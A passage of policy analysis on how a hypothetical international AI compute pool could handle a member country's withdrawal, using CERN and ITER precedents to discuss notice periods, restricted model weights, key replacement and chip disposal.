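| What it keeps | No share of what is left if CERN later closes | Its licences to the project's technology | No share of what is left if EuroHPC later closes |

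CERN has lost two members, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain at the end of the 1960s, both largely for financial reasons. Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN's convention does not specify what a departing member owes, and CERN addressed this separately in *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012).

ITER's terms make leaving much less attractive because a member that leaves saves little of the construction cost. They also stop the host from leaving and keeping a half-built reactor. But the agreement gives the other members no practical way to make a country that has left deliver a magnet, so a threat to leave can still work. It is easier to keep a departing country's contribution if it was paid in cash in advance.

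The example pool could combine these rules. No member could leave in the first five years, or the first ten if it is the host. A country that gave notice would leave at the end of the following year and pay its full contribution until then. This gives the other members one to two years to plan, but it also gives the departing country time to collect what it wants to take. Its access to restricted models should therefore end on the day it gives notice, while its ordinary projects continue.

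A country that withdraws could keep the weights of models that anyone may download, and any copies it already holds of unrestricted models. ITER's rule that licences survive withdrawal would be dangerous for restricted models, so the country should return or destroy any copies of those, though nobody could verify that it had done so. The key to the pool's backup is split into eight parts, and the pool should replace it because the departing country holds one of them.

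The pool cannot take back what a withdrawing country's researchers have learned, but it can make some of that knowledge less useful by replacing its secret test networks and all passwords. Secrecy agreements should continue to bind former staff, but a government that has left may not enforce them.

A member that leaves should not receive any chips. Thirty percent of the example pool is 6,000 accelerators, enough to train the 100-billion-weight model in about a month with no outside checks. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Because the pool is a company, the departing member would also own shares. It should have to sell them to the remaining members, or to a new member they have all accepted, at a price based on the machines' current value. If the host leaves, the other members should have the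 right to remove their share of the machines before the host's final payment falls due, though they would need the host's cooperation to get the machines off the site.
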